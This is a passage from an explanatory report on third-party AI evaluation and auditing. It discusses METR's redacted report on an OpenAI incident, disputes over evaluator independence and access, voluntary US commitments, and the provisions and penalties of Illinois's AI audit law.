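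OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed it to publish thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says this concern influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its findings. Because METR disclosed this, readers can take it into account. Most evaluations come with less explanation, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

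Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. A critic in the forum discussion *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and describes evaluators as subordinates who depend on the companies for access and end up helping their public relations. Someone replies that any law restricting AI companies will need people who can check compliance, so evaluation organisations could be useful even if the criticism is right. This is a persuasive reason to have skilled evaluators, but it does not make a rushed evaluation more informative.

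### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Tlaie and Farrell want evaluators to have much deeper access, but they accept that remote evaluation exposes a model to theft, manipulation and data leaks, and that governments may be among the attackers. An evaluator with a copy of the weights has to protect them as well as the developer does, and a small non-profit may not be able to. Tlaie and Farrell suggest combining secure enclaves with confidentiality agreements and strict rules for work at the developer's site. In 2025, they thought on-site evaluation was the best format but not yet feasible. METR's six days at OpenAI suggest that it has become possible in some circumstances, although METR was investigating one incident rather than evaluating a whole model.

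Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, a review of seven companies' policies, found that many companies block certain requests and can restrict the accounts of people who test their systems. These measures hinder independent researchers, but when a system is open to the public, the company cannot easily tell a researcher who asks for dangerous instructions from a criminal who does the same. Registering trusted researchers would help, as long as the company could not remove them for publishing unwelcome results.

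### Promises and legal duties

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluations of AI models were voluntary and that evaluators without existing ties to a company had limited access. US federal policy still relies on voluntary participation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). A month has about 20 working days, which is what AEF-1 recommends. But the framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September a coalition of advocates wrote to the president asking him to publish it (ARI, 2026).

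On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. Assessing practices can be valuable, but it may not involve testing the model. NPR also reports that the European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

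Illinois has gone further, becoming the first state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). AI companies supported the bill, Governing (2026) reports. Lawmakers amended it to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

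The Act addresses several of the evaluators' complaints:

| Issue | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Payment | The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result |
| Conflicts of interest | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor has to report any conflicts |
| Access | The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents |
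| Security | The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to work on its premises |
| Publication | The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report |

The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor. The developer also makes the redactions, though it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

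The auditor checks compliance and does not have to test the model. Each developer writes its own framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following that framework. If the framework commits the developer to a test with 1,000 questions, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran it, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether that many questions were enough. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, so readers can look for that information themselves.

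If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The bill text passed by the Illinois Senate sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendments after that vote. For the smallest company that the audit rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.
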